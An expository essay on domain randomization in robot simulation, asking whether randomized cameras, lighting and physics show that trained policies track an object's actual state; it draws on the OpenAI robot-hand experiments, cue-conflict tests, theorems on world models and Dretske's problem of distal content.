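# Randomized sensors in robot simulation as evidence about what policies track

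## Training robots in simulation with randomized sensors

Domain randomization is a method for training robots in simulation so that what they learn also works on a real machine. Engineers randomly vary the simulator's cameras, lighting, surfaces, friction and sensor noise, and train a single controller to cope with every version, rather than building one faithful copy of the real world. The method caught on in 2017, and OpenAI made it famous over the next two years with a robot hand that turned a block, and then a Rubik's cube, between its fingers. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) in simulation remains the main way to teach robot hands to turn objects.

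### A hand, a cube and some cameras

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used a task in which a robot hand, palm up, turns a plain block to a requested orientation, such as red face up and blue face left. Cameras film the block from several sides. They counted a success when the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the requested orientation, and then drew a new orientation at random.

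The state is everything about the hand and the cube that affects what happens next, including the cube's position, orientation, weight and slipperiness, and the angle and speed of each finger joint. A real robot receives only an observation, which consists of camera images and finger sensor readings, all slightly inaccurate and delayed. The latent state consists of the facts that matter for the task but that the robot never receives directly. The observation channel is everything between those facts and the robot's input, such as lenses, lamps, the paint on the cube, electrical noise and delay.

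The policy is the trained function, in practice a neural network, that turns observations into actions. For the OpenAI hand, an action meant choosing one of 11 small movements for each of 20 joints. The policy also receives the requested orientation. Robotics papers call this a "goal", but "target" is the safer word because the orientation is only another input, like a sensor reading.

After each action, the simulator returns a number called the reward. Here the reward is based on progress toward the target, with 5 added when the cube arrives and 20 subtracted when it falls. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Many policies also have a memory, a set of internal values that the network updates at every step and carries forward. Memory helps because the network can't tell from a single snapshot how heavy the cube is, or where it went when a finger hid it.

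In the OpenAI system, a separate network estimated the cube's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images, and the policy took that estimate as input. Other systems feed the pixels straight to the policy. In both cases, the simulator computes the reward from the exact state, not the images, so changing the cube's color doesn't change the reward for the same finger movement.

### Why simulate, and why one simulator is not enough

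*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual reasons for not training on a real robot. Random exploration can be dangerous on hardware, and a learner may need a million tries or more, which would take a physical robot thousands of hours. Simulated hands are cheap and don't break. *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (2026) trained 8,192 of them in parallel. The Rubik's cube policy of Akkaya and colleagues trained on roughly 13 thousand years of simulated experience.

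A policy trained in only one fixed simulator tends to fail on the real robot, and roboticists call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap. The gap arises partly because simulators are inaccurate. They leave out gear backlash, wear and bending, and low-fidelity renderers produce images without the detail and noise of real ones. Engineers can measure the robot and tune the simulator to match, but this is slow and error-prone.

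Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from training itself, which searches for whatever earns reward in the simulator, including tricks that work only there. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave this as a reason not to train under a single model of the physics. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues found that some of their policies learned to reorient a peg by dropping it above the hole and grabbing it again. This worked in simulation but needed timing that real grippers could not reliably achieve.

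### The objective

Call one complete collection of simulator settings a world, $m$. Write $\pi_\theta$ for a policy whose network weights are $\theta$, and $J^{(m)}(\pi_\theta)$ for the total reward that this policy collects on average in world $m$, with later rewards counting slightly less than early ones. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, state the objective as

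$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_\phi}\left[ J^{(m)}(\pi_\theta) \right]$$

Training looks for the policy weights that give the highest total reward per run, averaged over many simulated worlds drawn from the distribution $p_\phi$. Here $\phi$ is the set of numbers that describe the distribution, such as the smallest and largest cube mass the simulator may produce.

The formula does not include the real robot. The method relies on reality resembling one more draw, and how closely it does depends on $\phi$, which engineers have mostly picked by hand. Vuong and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by using a second simulator in place of reality. Adjusting $\phi$ with an optimizer for that simulator improved performance there by an average of 102 percent for a hopping robot and 80 percent for a walking one, compared with a default distribution.

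Training maximizes average reward across the randomized simulated worlds, so a policy can fail in rare ones and still score well. Any behavior that works across these worlds gets full reward, whether or not it works for the reason the designers intended.

### What can vary: the channel, the dynamics, the reward

A world bundles together quite different things, and robustness to one says little about robustness to another.

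Observation-channel randomization changes how the world looks to the robot, but not the world itself. The simulator can shift or tilt a camera or change its field of view. It can add, move and dim lamps, repaint the cube and the background, scatter irrelevant objects called distractors, and blur or recolor the image. It can also delay sensor readings or drop some of them, as sometimes happens when a finger hides a marker from a tracking camera.

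With noise, the timing matters as well as the size. Akkaya and colleagues turned each true reading $o_0$ into

$$o = o_0 n_0 + n_1 + n_2$$

where the simulator draws $n_0$ and $n_1$ once per episode (one attempt, from the start until the cube falls, time runs out or the hand has reached 50 targets) and draws $n_2$ afresh at every step. The episode-long terms imitate a badly calibrated sensor that is wrong in the same way all afternoon. The step-by-step term imitates jitter. Averaging a few readings takes care of jitter and does nothing about a constant error, so the two kinds of noise ask different things of a policy. Visual settings have the same split. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DexMani*, who trained hands with cameras and touch sensors to twist caps and faucets, redrew object color, light direction and camera position at each reset, and brightness, contrast and pixel noise at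 every frame.

Dynamics randomization changes the physics. Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck while 95 settings varied, among them the mass of each arm segment, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Most of these stayed fixed within an episode, which gave a policy with memory time to adapt. (Sensor noise was also among the 95, so published labels don't always respect the line between physics and sensing.)

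Checking which parameters actually varied is useful, because code can draw random values that never reach the simulator. *Aero Hand Open* (2026), which describes a cube-turning hand, reports that its code drew a random cube friction and mass but overwrote both before the simulator could use them. Every simulated cube therefore had the same friction and weighed 69.2 grams. The paper lists both properties as not randomized and claims no robustness to variation in either.

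Unlike the other parts of the simulation, the reward function stayed fixed in training for all the robots described here, although Vuong and colleagues' notation allows each world to have its own. Targets often change at random, but the policy receives the target as an input and the reward function rewards reaching it, so the rule connecting target to reward is the same in every draw. Yin and colleagues even used one reward function, with identical weights, for all six of their tasks.

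### Reality as one more variation

Tobin and colleagues popularized randomizing the camera's view with an experiment that involved no learned policy. They trained a network to report the coordinates of an object on a table from a single camera image. All the training images came from a crude renderer, with no attempt at realism. For each image, the simulator placed up to ten distractor objects and covered every surface with a random flat color, gradient or checkerboard. It also varied the number and position of the lights, put the camera somewhere in a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimeters, and turned it by up to 0.1 radians. They hypothesized that with enough variety in simulation, the real world would look to the network like another variation.

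On 480 real webcam images of eight geometric shapes, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimeters on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters on simulated images. A robot using these estimates with ordinary motion-planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials with cluttered scenes.

The team then removed or reduced parts of the randomization one at a time. Without distractors in training, the error on real scenes with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters. With fewer than 1,000 different texturings, accuracy fell sharply. Leaving out the random image noise made almost no difference. So the network had become robust specifically to what had varied. Because colors were random, they carried no information about which object was which, leaving only size and shape as cues. But the height of the table never changed in simulation, so the network could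 build that height into its estimates.

This result is limited evidence about policies. The network learned from the correct coordinates, so training pushed it directly toward reporting position, whereas a policy that learns from reward is not directly trained to do that.

### Letting the ranges grow

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand is tedious, and ranges that are too wide at the start can stop a policy from learning anything. Akkaya and colleagues dealt with both problems through automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens each range only when the policy can handle its edge. For the control policy it goes like this:

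1. Start every range at a single value, taken from measurements of the real robot.
2. Draw a world by picking each setting uniformly between its current lower and upper bounds.
3. Half the time, just train in that world. The other half, choose one setting at random, pin it to its lower or upper bound, leave the others as drawn, and run the policy there.
4. Add the number of targets the policy reached to a tally for that particular bound.
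5. When the tally holds 240 runs, average them and clear it. If the average is 20 or more, push the bound outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, pull the bound inward by the same amount. Otherwise leave it.

This loop repeats throughout training. The same procedure trained the network that estimated the cube's pose, but it varied lighting, camera and color settings instead of physics, and it measured performance by the share of sufficiently accurate estimates instead of targets reached.

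To measure how far the ranges have spread, the team used an entropy, which for uniform ranges comes down to the average logarithm of their widths:

$$\mathcal{H}(P_\phi) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of settings, $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the bounds of setting $i$, and entropy is measured in nats per dimension (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). If every range has width 1, the entropy is 0, and narrower ranges make it negative. In *EigenDEXplore*, Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) trained a cube-turning hand with ADR and compared methods at an entropy of −0.5, which corresponds to a typical width of about 0.6.

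Those widths are in rescaled units. For cube size, a width of 1 means that the largest cube is about 16 percent bigger than the smallest, but for another setting it could mean a far larger change. The entropy is an average, so it can be high even if one setting barely varied.

ADR also can't widen the range of a parameter that the simulator doesn't have. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledged this and compensated by using small networks with random weights to disturb the hand's movements and push the cube. These networks helped more than a trained adversary did, which the team attributed to their greater variety.

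### What a 2026 system randomizes

Yin and colleagues give an unusually full account of a current set-up, a robot arm with a gripper that inserts pegs, screws in table legs and assembles drawers. One policy first learns by reinforcement learning from exact object positions. A second network then learns to copy its actions from three camera feeds, using 80,000 simulated runs. The main ranges were these:

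| Part of the world | What varied | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Position of the two fixed cameras | ±5 cm per axis |
| Cameras | Position of the wrist camera | ±1 cm |
| Surfaces | Image texture or plain random color | 957 textures, used half the time |
| Lighting | Surrounding light, with random rotation and brightness | 920 lighting conditions |
| Image | Blur, color shifts, noise, occasional grayscale | Grayscale in 5% of cases |
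| Dynamics | Mass of the object the robot inserts | 20 to 200 g |
| Dynamics | Motor delay | 0 to 2 steps |
| Reward | Nothing | |

On the real robot, with no further training, the image-based policy succeeded in 85 percent of peg trials, 56 percent of leg trials and 15 percent of drawer trials. A policy trained to imitate 100 human demonstrations succeeded in about 2 percent of trials on each task. A run counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the robot could retry. It succeeded on the first attempt in 22 percent of peg trials.

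These figures are weaker evidence about lighting than the 920 conditions suggest, because the team mounted a stage light over the table to keep the real illumination constant. They do provide some evidence about irrelevant objects. For the drawer task, the team bolted down an extra bracket, and the policy largely ignored it, which the team thought was probably an effect of the randomization. The team had not randomized the delay between camera and action. The policy coped with the real system's 40 milliseconds, but when the team slowed the network's computation to 60 milliseconds, the arm began to jitter and performance dropped substantially.

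Randomizing a feature makes it useless as a cue but doesn't affect features that are the same in every simulated world. In the example of the hand and the cube, a policy that infers the cube's orientation will earn reward in every simulated world. So will a policy that relies on a mark that always sits next to the simulated cube's red face. Both policies get the same score in training, and if the real cube has the mark, both succeed there too. Success therefore doesn't show whether a policy has learned to respond to the cube's orientation or to the mark.

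## What it means for a policy to track the state of the world

A policy tracks a variable if its actions change when the variable changes and stay the same when only the variable's appearance changes. For example, a robot's policy might respond to a cube's orientation or to a mark beside the cube's red face. Finding out which requires changing one of them, holding everything else fixed, and observing what the robot does.

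In symbols, let $s$ be the latent state, $e$ the settings of the observation channel (camera position, lamps, paint) and $o = f(s, e)$ the observation that the two produce together. A policy $\pi$ tracks $s$ over a set $E$ of channel settings if

$$\pi(f(s,e)) = \pi(f(s,e')) \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in E$$

and if $\pi(f(s,e)) \neq \pi(f(s',e))$ whenever the states $s$ and $s'$ call for different actions. For a policy with memory, $o$ stands for the whole sequence of observations so far. No real network satisfies the equation exactly, so in practice the useful quantities are sizes: how far the arm's movement shifts when the object moves a centimeter, and how far it shifts when the camera does.

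A lot depends on the set $E$. Paint belongs to the channel, so moving the mark changes $e$ and leaves $s$ alone. If the mark sits beside the red face in every setting in $E$, the mark-reading policy meets both conditions. It tracks orientation over the training worlds and stops doing so in a world where someone has painted the mark elsewhere. "This policy tracks the cube" is therefore an unfinished statement until somebody names the changes it covers. (It also concerns only what the actions depend on, and leaves open which outcome the policy selects them to bring about.)

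### Three policies with one training score

Three quite different policies can come out of the same training run with the same score. One estimates the cube's orientation from whatever the image offers, such as edges, corners and the layout of the faces. Another follows the mark. The last one stores a separate rule for each appearance that it met in training, so that it has one way of reading the cube under yellow light and an unrelated way of reading it under blue light. Interventions bring out the differences:

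| What changes | Estimates the orientation | Follows the mark | Stores a rule per appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cube turns, and its mark with it | Responds correctly | Responds correctly | Responds correctly |
| The light changes to another color from training | No change | No change | No change |
| The light changes to a color never used in training | Little or no change | No change while the mark is visible | Unpredictable |
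| The mark moves to the blue face and the cube stays still | No change | Acts as if the cube had turned | Unpredictable |

Training includes only the first two rows. The last row is a cue-conflict test, which separates two things that always occurred together in training to see which one the policy follows.

Such tests need care, because the separated scene is new to the policy. If the hand fumbles after the mark moves, the policy may have been following the mark, or the strange picture may have thrown it off. The result is informative if the hand turns the cube by exactly the amount that the mark's new position would call for. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) had a related problem in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, which studied simulated robots that acted on camera images. They blurred one patch of the image at a time and recorded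 how much the network's output changed, but some agents confused the blurred patch with the target. Because the blur had added a new cue to the picture, the researchers switched to covering patches with the matching part of an average image made from many frames.

### The argument from randomization

Engineers randomize the channel in the hope that only the estimating policy survives. The reasoning runs like this:

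1. In every simulated world, the reward depends only on the state, the target and the robot's actions.
2. The simulator varies appearance independently of the state.
3. Appearance varies too widely for a network to store a separate rule for each version.
4. So any policy that scores well across the simulated worlds responds to the state.

The premise about reward is almost guaranteed to hold, since the simulator computes the reward from the exact state. But the policy need not depend on the state just because the reward does. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example of a world with three states, two of which look the same to the agent. Reaching the third state takes a different action from each of the two look-alike states. A memoryless policy that always makes the same choice for the same observation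 never gets there. A policy that picks its actions by coin toss gets there with probability one, without responding to anything. This works because the example has no deadline. Robots usually receive less reward for finishing late, which gives their policies some incentive to sense the state before acting. But a rough estimate of the state can be enough when a robot can try again. Yin and colleagues' peg-inserting policy, for example, usually needed more than one attempt.

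The independence premise holds for everything the simulator draws at random, but it fails for anything that moves with the cube in every world, such as the mark. A table that never moves carries no information about the object, but it gives the policy a fixed point to measure from, as the constant table height did for Tobin and colleagues' network.

A channel setting can matter to a policy even when it is independent of the state of the world. A camera's offset carries no information about where the object is, but a policy can combine it with the image to locate the object, which it can't do from the image alone. So the best policy often has to measure such settings, and ignoring them is frequently worse.

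A policy trained on randomized visuals may partly memorize them. Yin and colleagues' textures and lighting conditions make about 880,000 combinations, before counting camera movement. A network is unlikely to store a separate rule for each, but one rule for flat colors and another for photographic textures would already be a kind of memorizing, and a network can easily store two rules. Dai and colleagues found that agents trained on randomized visuals could fail on the simulator's plain default look, which is much simpler than anything they had trained on. This would be odd if the policy had learned to ignore appearance, but natural if it had learned the randomized images as a family. Memorizing and estimating aren't sharply distinct, because a large enough set of stored rules, blended smoothly from one to the next, behaves exactly like an estimator inside the training range.

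Randomization therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the list. A behavior that survives it responds to the state, to something that coincided with the state in every simulated world, or to the state measured relative to something that never moved.

### A camera that is off by five centimeters

A numerical example shows the difference between these cases. Suppose an object lies along a line on a table, and its position $x$ varies from run to run around the middle of the table with a standard deviation of 5 cm. For each run, the simulator also shifts the camera by a new random offset $b$ with the same standard deviation. The policy gets one reading, $y = x + b$.

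If the reading is 8 cm, where should the gripper go? Half of the 8 cm is, on average, the object's doing and half the camera's, so the best guess (for bell-curve distributions) is 4 cm:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 5^2}\, y = \frac{y}{2}, \qquad \text{typical error} = \sqrt{\frac{5^2 \cdot 5^2}{5^2 + 5^2}} \approx 3.5 \text{ cm}$$

A policy that ignores the camera and always reaches for the middle has a typical error of 5 cm, as does one that reaches exactly where the camera reading places the object. With a gripper that tolerates errors up to 3 cm, each succeeds about 45 percent of the time. A policy that reaches halfway between the middle and the reading succeeds about 60 percent of the time, so training would favor it. But this policy does not track the object, because its aim shifts by 1 cm whether the object or the camera moves 2 cm. A single reading can't distinguish the two movements,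 and further readings don't help because the camera's offset stays the same throughout the run.

Now let the camera see the gripper as well. The gripper is at position $g$, and the camera misplaces it by the same offset, so its reading is $y_g = g + b$. Subtracting gives

$$y - y_g = (x + b) - (g + b) = x - g$$

and the offset is gone. With the object at 6 cm, the gripper at −10 cm and an offset of 3 cm, the readings are 9 and −7. The difference is 16 cm, which is exactly how far the gripper has to travel. If each reading carries a further 0.3 cm of random noise, the typical error is about 0.4 cm, against 3.5 cm before. This policy shifts its aim by the full amount when the object moves and not at all when the camera does.

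Strictly, the policy tracks the distance between the object and the gripper. To get the object's position on the table, it has to add the gripper's position $g$, which it receives from the joint sensors. If those sensors are off by 2 cm, the object's calculated position will be too, but a policy that just commands "move 16 cm to the right" will still reach the object.

Other changes do break the subtraction. It is impossible if a finger hides the object or the gripper leaves the picture. A lens that magnifies everything by 10 percent turns 16 cm into 17.6 cm, but that error mostly corrects itself if the policy measures again, because the remaining distance is only 1.6 cm and the next error is a tenth of that. A shifted sticker is worse because measuring again gives the same error. If the network has learned to find the gripper by a sticker on its side, and the sticker sits 3 cm further along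 on the real robot, every reach ends 3 cm off.

The table can cause a less obvious failure. If its edge is also visible and always in the same known place in simulation, it reveals the camera's offset as well as the gripper does. Each reading is noisy, so the most accurate policy in training averages the two, which reduces the typical error from 0.42 to 0.37 cm. Training therefore slightly favors relying on the table. If the real table is 4 cm out of place, this policy misses by 2 cm.

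A cue-conflict test would quickly find the problem. The test moves the table 4 cm, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures where the gripper lands. No error means that the policy uses the gripper, a 4 cm error means that it uses the table, and a 2 cm error means that it weights the two equally. Randomizing the table's position in simulation would have easily prevented the problem, but only if someone had thought to do it. If the position had varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 1 cm, the best weight on the table would have dropped from 50 percent to about 8 percent, and the real 4 cm shift would have caused an error of about 0.3 cm.

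### What a theorem about altered images guarantees

There is a formal result close to the argument from randomization. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied networks that learn from images without labels. The usual recipe takes a picture, makes an altered copy of it (cropped, say, or recolored), and trains the network to give both the same code, a short list of numbers. They divide whatever produced the picture into content, which the alteration leaves alone, and style, which it may change. Content corresponds to $s$ in the notation above and style to $e$. For an encoder $h$ and a pair of images $o = f(s,e)$ and $\tilde{o} = f(s,\tilde{e})$, training minimizes

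$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert h(o) - h(\tilde{o}) \rVert^2 \,\right] - H(h(o))$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the codes spread out. The left-hand term pulls the two codes together, and the entropy term prevents the trivial solution of giving every picture the same code. The codes from any smooth encoder that minimizes this expression provably contain all the information about the content and none about the style.

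The proof assumes that the rendering function $f$ is smooth and invertible, so each picture comes from exactly one combination of content and style. Content and style must vary continuously, and practically every combination of them must be possible. Each style variable must have some chance of changing between the two pictures, though it need not change alone. The code must have as many numbers as there are content variables. The proof also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

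In the camera example, invertibility means that the readings determine every unknown. The single reading $x + b$ combines two unknowns, and no encoder can separate them. When the gripper is in view and the joint sensors give its position, there are three readings for three unknowns, and each set of readings has one solution. The invertibility assumption therefore holds while the gripper is visible and fails if a finger covers the lens.

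Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem has two limits. It recovers content only up to an invertible transformation, so the code might hold two mixtures of the object's position and height rather than a separate number for each. More seriously, "content" means whatever the alterations never changed. If the mark stays beside the red face in every picture, the content includes both the cube and its mark, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that choosing the alterations implicitly decides what counts as content.

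Their experiments show how badly the choice of alterations can go. They rendered seven kinds of object, such as a teapot, a hare and a dragon, in colored surroundings, trained encoders on pictures altered in various ways, and then tried to recover each original variable from the code, scoring the recovery on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the only alteration was cropping small patches, the background color scored 1.00 and the kind of object scored 0.14. Cropping doesn't change colors, so color was easy to keep constant. With cropping and color distortion together, the kind of object scored 1.00 and the background color 0.02.

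The theorem is encouraging for robots because it shows that varied appearance can be enough to isolate the state. But the evidence is indirect, since the theorem requires a training signal that compares two pictures of the same state, and reward doesn't provide one. A policy trained on reward may discard parts of the state that don't affect its score and keep traces of the channel that do no harm in training.

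### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

Another line of theory starts from behavior instead of images. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of the claim that an agent that copes with enough different conditions has learned how its world works. Their agent makes a single decision and receives a utility, in an environment made up of variables that cause one another. Someone intervenes on those variables, for instance by fixing or shifting one, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent chooses optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its choices determine the whole causal network behind the utility, apart from freak cases. If it falls slightly short of optimal, they determine an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

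The proof works by finding the mixture at which the agent switches its decision. Suppose an object is on the right with an unknown probability $p$, and the agent bets on left or right. With probability $q$, someone forces the object to the left. The best bet changes from right to left when the two sides are equally likely, which happens at $q = (p - \tfrac{1}{2})/p$. An agent that switches at $q = 0.375$ must be acting as though $p$ were 0.8. Enough bets of this kind recover every probability in the network, including those for variables the agent never observes.

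The success of a robot trained with domain randomization doesn't by itself show that the robot has a causal model of the cube. The theorem requires good performance under interventions on all the environment's variables, which would include moving the mark while the cube stays still. Domain randomization covers only the interventions that the engineers programmed. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to imply a less complete model. That seems right, and the missing parts would be the relations that nobody varied. Their proofs also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. They think this assumption is mainly a convenience, but a robot hand that turns a cube violates it.

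Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dropped that restriction and changed the kind of generality. Here the environment stays put and the goals vary. The agent acts step by step in a world with finitely many states, sees the state exactly, and receives goals that consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in order. Its success rate on each goal is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable. From its choices alone, one can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

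$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again uses a forced choice. The agent can commit either to "this action will have this result at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts" or to "more than $k$ times", and the value of $k$ at which it switches gives an estimate of the result's probability. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.11 for goals with 51 sub-goals and about 0.05 for goals with 201. The bound is uninformative for a single sub-goal, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no model. A cube-turning policy receives one goal orientation at a time, so the theorem assumes far more ability than such a policy has shown.

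It also assumes that the agent sees the state, which a robot with randomized sensors does not. Cifuentes extended the result to agents that see only observations and found, oddly, that a near-optimal agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities even in a world where every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that for these goals it is optimal to move at random, and the only decision that matters is the opening bet on which outcome is likelier. The agent can reach a goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals are stated in terms of observations instead, an optimal agent needn't know the underlying world.

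Having a model of the world is different from tracking its current state. An agent may have the right probabilities for what happens when a finger pushes a cube and still not know which way up the cube is now.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to tracking. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the right answer to a question about the future is "yes" after one and "no" after the other, with at least 90 percent confidence each time. A policy whose memory treats the two histories alike must answer wrongly after one of them. If this happens in 10 percent of test cases, the policy must fall short of the best possible success rate by at least about 4 percent on average. Good performance therefore requires a policy's memory to keep certain distinctions, but only those that are tested. Experiments on particular robots are needed to find out what those distinctions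 are about. Nayebi proves that two worlds with different underlying probabilities can call for exactly the same yes-or-no bets, and observes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states its tasks never test.

### Dretske's version of the problem

Philosophers face the same difficulty in explaining what animals' brain states are about. Some state of a toad's brain occurs whenever a worm crawls past. Why is that state about the worm, rather than the worm-shaped pattern on the toad's retina, which is also there every time? This is the problem of distal content, "distal" meaning far off. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that informational theories, which identify what a state is about by what it carries information about, tend to pick the wrong link in the causal chain from the worm to the brain state. Fred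 Dretske proposed a solution in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", and Garson reconstructs and defends it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*

Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them toward water without oxygen, where they thrive. According to lecture notes from the University of Houston, the magnet's direction goes along with the Earth's magnetic field, "down", and oxygen-free water. Dretske began by conceding that nothing determines which of these an organism with a single detector represents.

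A kangaroo rat can see a rattlesnake or hear one, and either is enough to put its brain into the same state, $R$. That state can't be about the snake's look, since the sound also produces it, and it can't be about the sound, since the look also produces it. The snake is the only thing common to both routes. The argument from randomization, made three decades later, has the same form, with many random textures in place of sight and hearing.

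One objection is that $R$ might be about "this look or that sound". Dretske replied that the rat can learn new signs of snakes, such as a smell, so the list of triggers has no fixed end, and no particular list can be what $R$ stands for over the rat's life. But Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that this appeal to learning fails to explain how a creature could ever misrepresent anything.

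A newer reply, from Peter Schulte in 2018, relies on perceptual constancy. A tennis ball looks about the same size as it flies toward you, though its image on your retina grows. Because many different retinal images lead to the same visual state, Schulte argues, that state must represent the ball. To rule out the long list of retinal images as the content, he adds a rule that the content is the most natural, or least list-like, of the normal causes. Garson objects that constancy is only a special case of Dretske's many routes to one state, and that the naturalness rule is ad hoc. On Garson's view, content depends on function, and the mechanism's function in the species is to respond to whatever signs learning recruits, not to a finite list of stimuli.

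The subtraction in the camera example carries over to a robot as a constancy mechanism in Schulte's sense, since it gives one answer for many camera positions. Learning carries over less well. Automatic domain randomization keeps adding new appearances during training, much as the rat keeps adding new signs, but this stops if the engineers then freeze the network. One could still follow Garson and hold that training selected the network for responding to the cube through whatever images the simulator supplied. That would settle what the network's internal state is about, but it would not help anyone predict what the hand does when the light turns a color that the simulator never drew. The hypothesis that the policy responds to a fixed list of appearances and the hypothesis that it tracks the cube predict different behavior in that case, and this can be tested.

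Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises the worry that tracking theories, on which a state is about whatever it tracks, have trouble with errors that are the same every time. This worry applies better to the table than to the light. A policy with the simulated table height built in would misjudge the height of every object on a lower table by the same amount in every run. It is unclear whether the policy would be wrong about the object or right about something else, such as the object's height above an imaginary table.

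Garson distinguishes the problem of distance from what philosophers call the vertical problem. Even if the toad's brain state is about the thing out there, it might represent that thing as a worm, as something edible, or just as a small long object moving lengthwise. Randomized sensors bear on the distance problem, because they vary everything between the object and the policy. The mark beside the red face is an example of the vertical problem. Schulte has a similar thought experiment, in which toads need potassium and hunt insects that turn red when they have eaten it. The toads snap at red insects, and every red insect in their history was full of potassium. To find out which property triggers the snap, one would have to show them a red insect without potassium. Varying the light on ordinary insects would not help, since redness and potassium would still occur together.

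## Robot hands with a separate network trained to report the object's pose

For its 2018 and 2019 robot hands, OpenAI trained a network to report the object's pose, using correct poses from the simulator, and trained the policy separately. This separation makes the hands easier to interpret than robots that act directly on images, but it also narrows what we can learn from their success.

### The 2018 hand

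Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block to a series of target orientations. At each step the policy received 22 numbers giving the positions of the five fingertips and the block, and the rotation still needed to reach the target. The team accidentally left out the block's current orientation, but this made little difference because the remaining rotation already contains what the policy needs.

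The policy received neither images nor readings from the hand's touch sensors, which measure the pressure of a fluid inside each fingertip. That pressure depends on temperature and the weather as well as on contact, and the team judged it too hard to simulate. So they made the observations transferable partly by choosing sensors that a simulator could imitate.

In the laboratory, 16 tracking cameras located markers on the fingertips. The block's pose came either from markers of the same kind or from a vision network looking through three ordinary cameras about 50 centimeters away. To train this network, the team ran the finished policy in simulation until they had collected one million states. They rendered these states with random lights, materials and camera positions, and adjusted the network to minimize

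$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h(o) - s_{\text{pose}} \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $h(o)$ is the network's output for the images $o$ (three numbers for position and four for orientation) and $s_{\text{pose}}$ is the true pose in the simulator. Unlike the codes in von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, each output has a fixed meaning from the start.

In the randomized images, the robot could be any color, four to six lights could shine from anywhere overhead, and contrast varied from half to one and a half times normal. But the hue of the block's faces stayed within 1 percent of the measured real colors. The faces of a plain cube all have the same shape, so their surfaces have to differ to show whether red or blue is up. Tobin and colleagues could randomize colors completely because their objects differed in shape.

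These were the average errors:

| Test images | Orientation error | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Unity, the renderer used in training | 2.71° | 3.12 mm |
| MuJoCo, a renderer not used in training | 3.23° | 3.71 mm |
| Real cameras | 5.01° | 9.27 mm |

The real test set had 992 samples. The team took the true pose from the tracking markers, which were slightly misplaced and delayed, so part of the 9 millimeters may be measurement error.

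Training tilted each camera by up to 3 degrees, and a tilt of 1.5 degrees makes a block half a meter away appear about 13 millimeters out of place. If the test renderings had the same tilts, the network's 3-millimeter error in simulation means that it was correcting for the camera, probably by using the hand as a reference point, which would be the same subtraction as in the gripper example.

On the real robot, the team counted how many targets in a row the hand reached, allowing 80 seconds for each. Over ten trials, the median was 13 with marker tracking and 11.5 with the vision network, so replacing the markers with cameras reduced performance only slightly. The team also found that putting up a white background and wiping the block with a tacky cloth between trials, to remove debris from the hand, improved performance, so randomized training had evidently not made the network robust to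 dirt and backgrounds.

### An accurate estimate was not enough

The two networks trained separately, so the policy was not exposed to the vision network's errors during training. To prepare it for them, the team added noise to the simulated pose. One error stayed constant for a whole episode, with a standard deviation of 5 millimeters in position and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in orientation. Another changed at every step.

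They then trained a policy without observation noise. With the vision network supplying the pose, this policy's median on the real robot was 3.5 successive rotations, against 11.5 for the policy trained with noise. With marker tracking, which is accurate to a fraction of a millimeter, the gap was smaller, 8.5 against 13. This fits the explanation that a policy trained only on exact poses responds to every error in the reported pose as if the block had moved.

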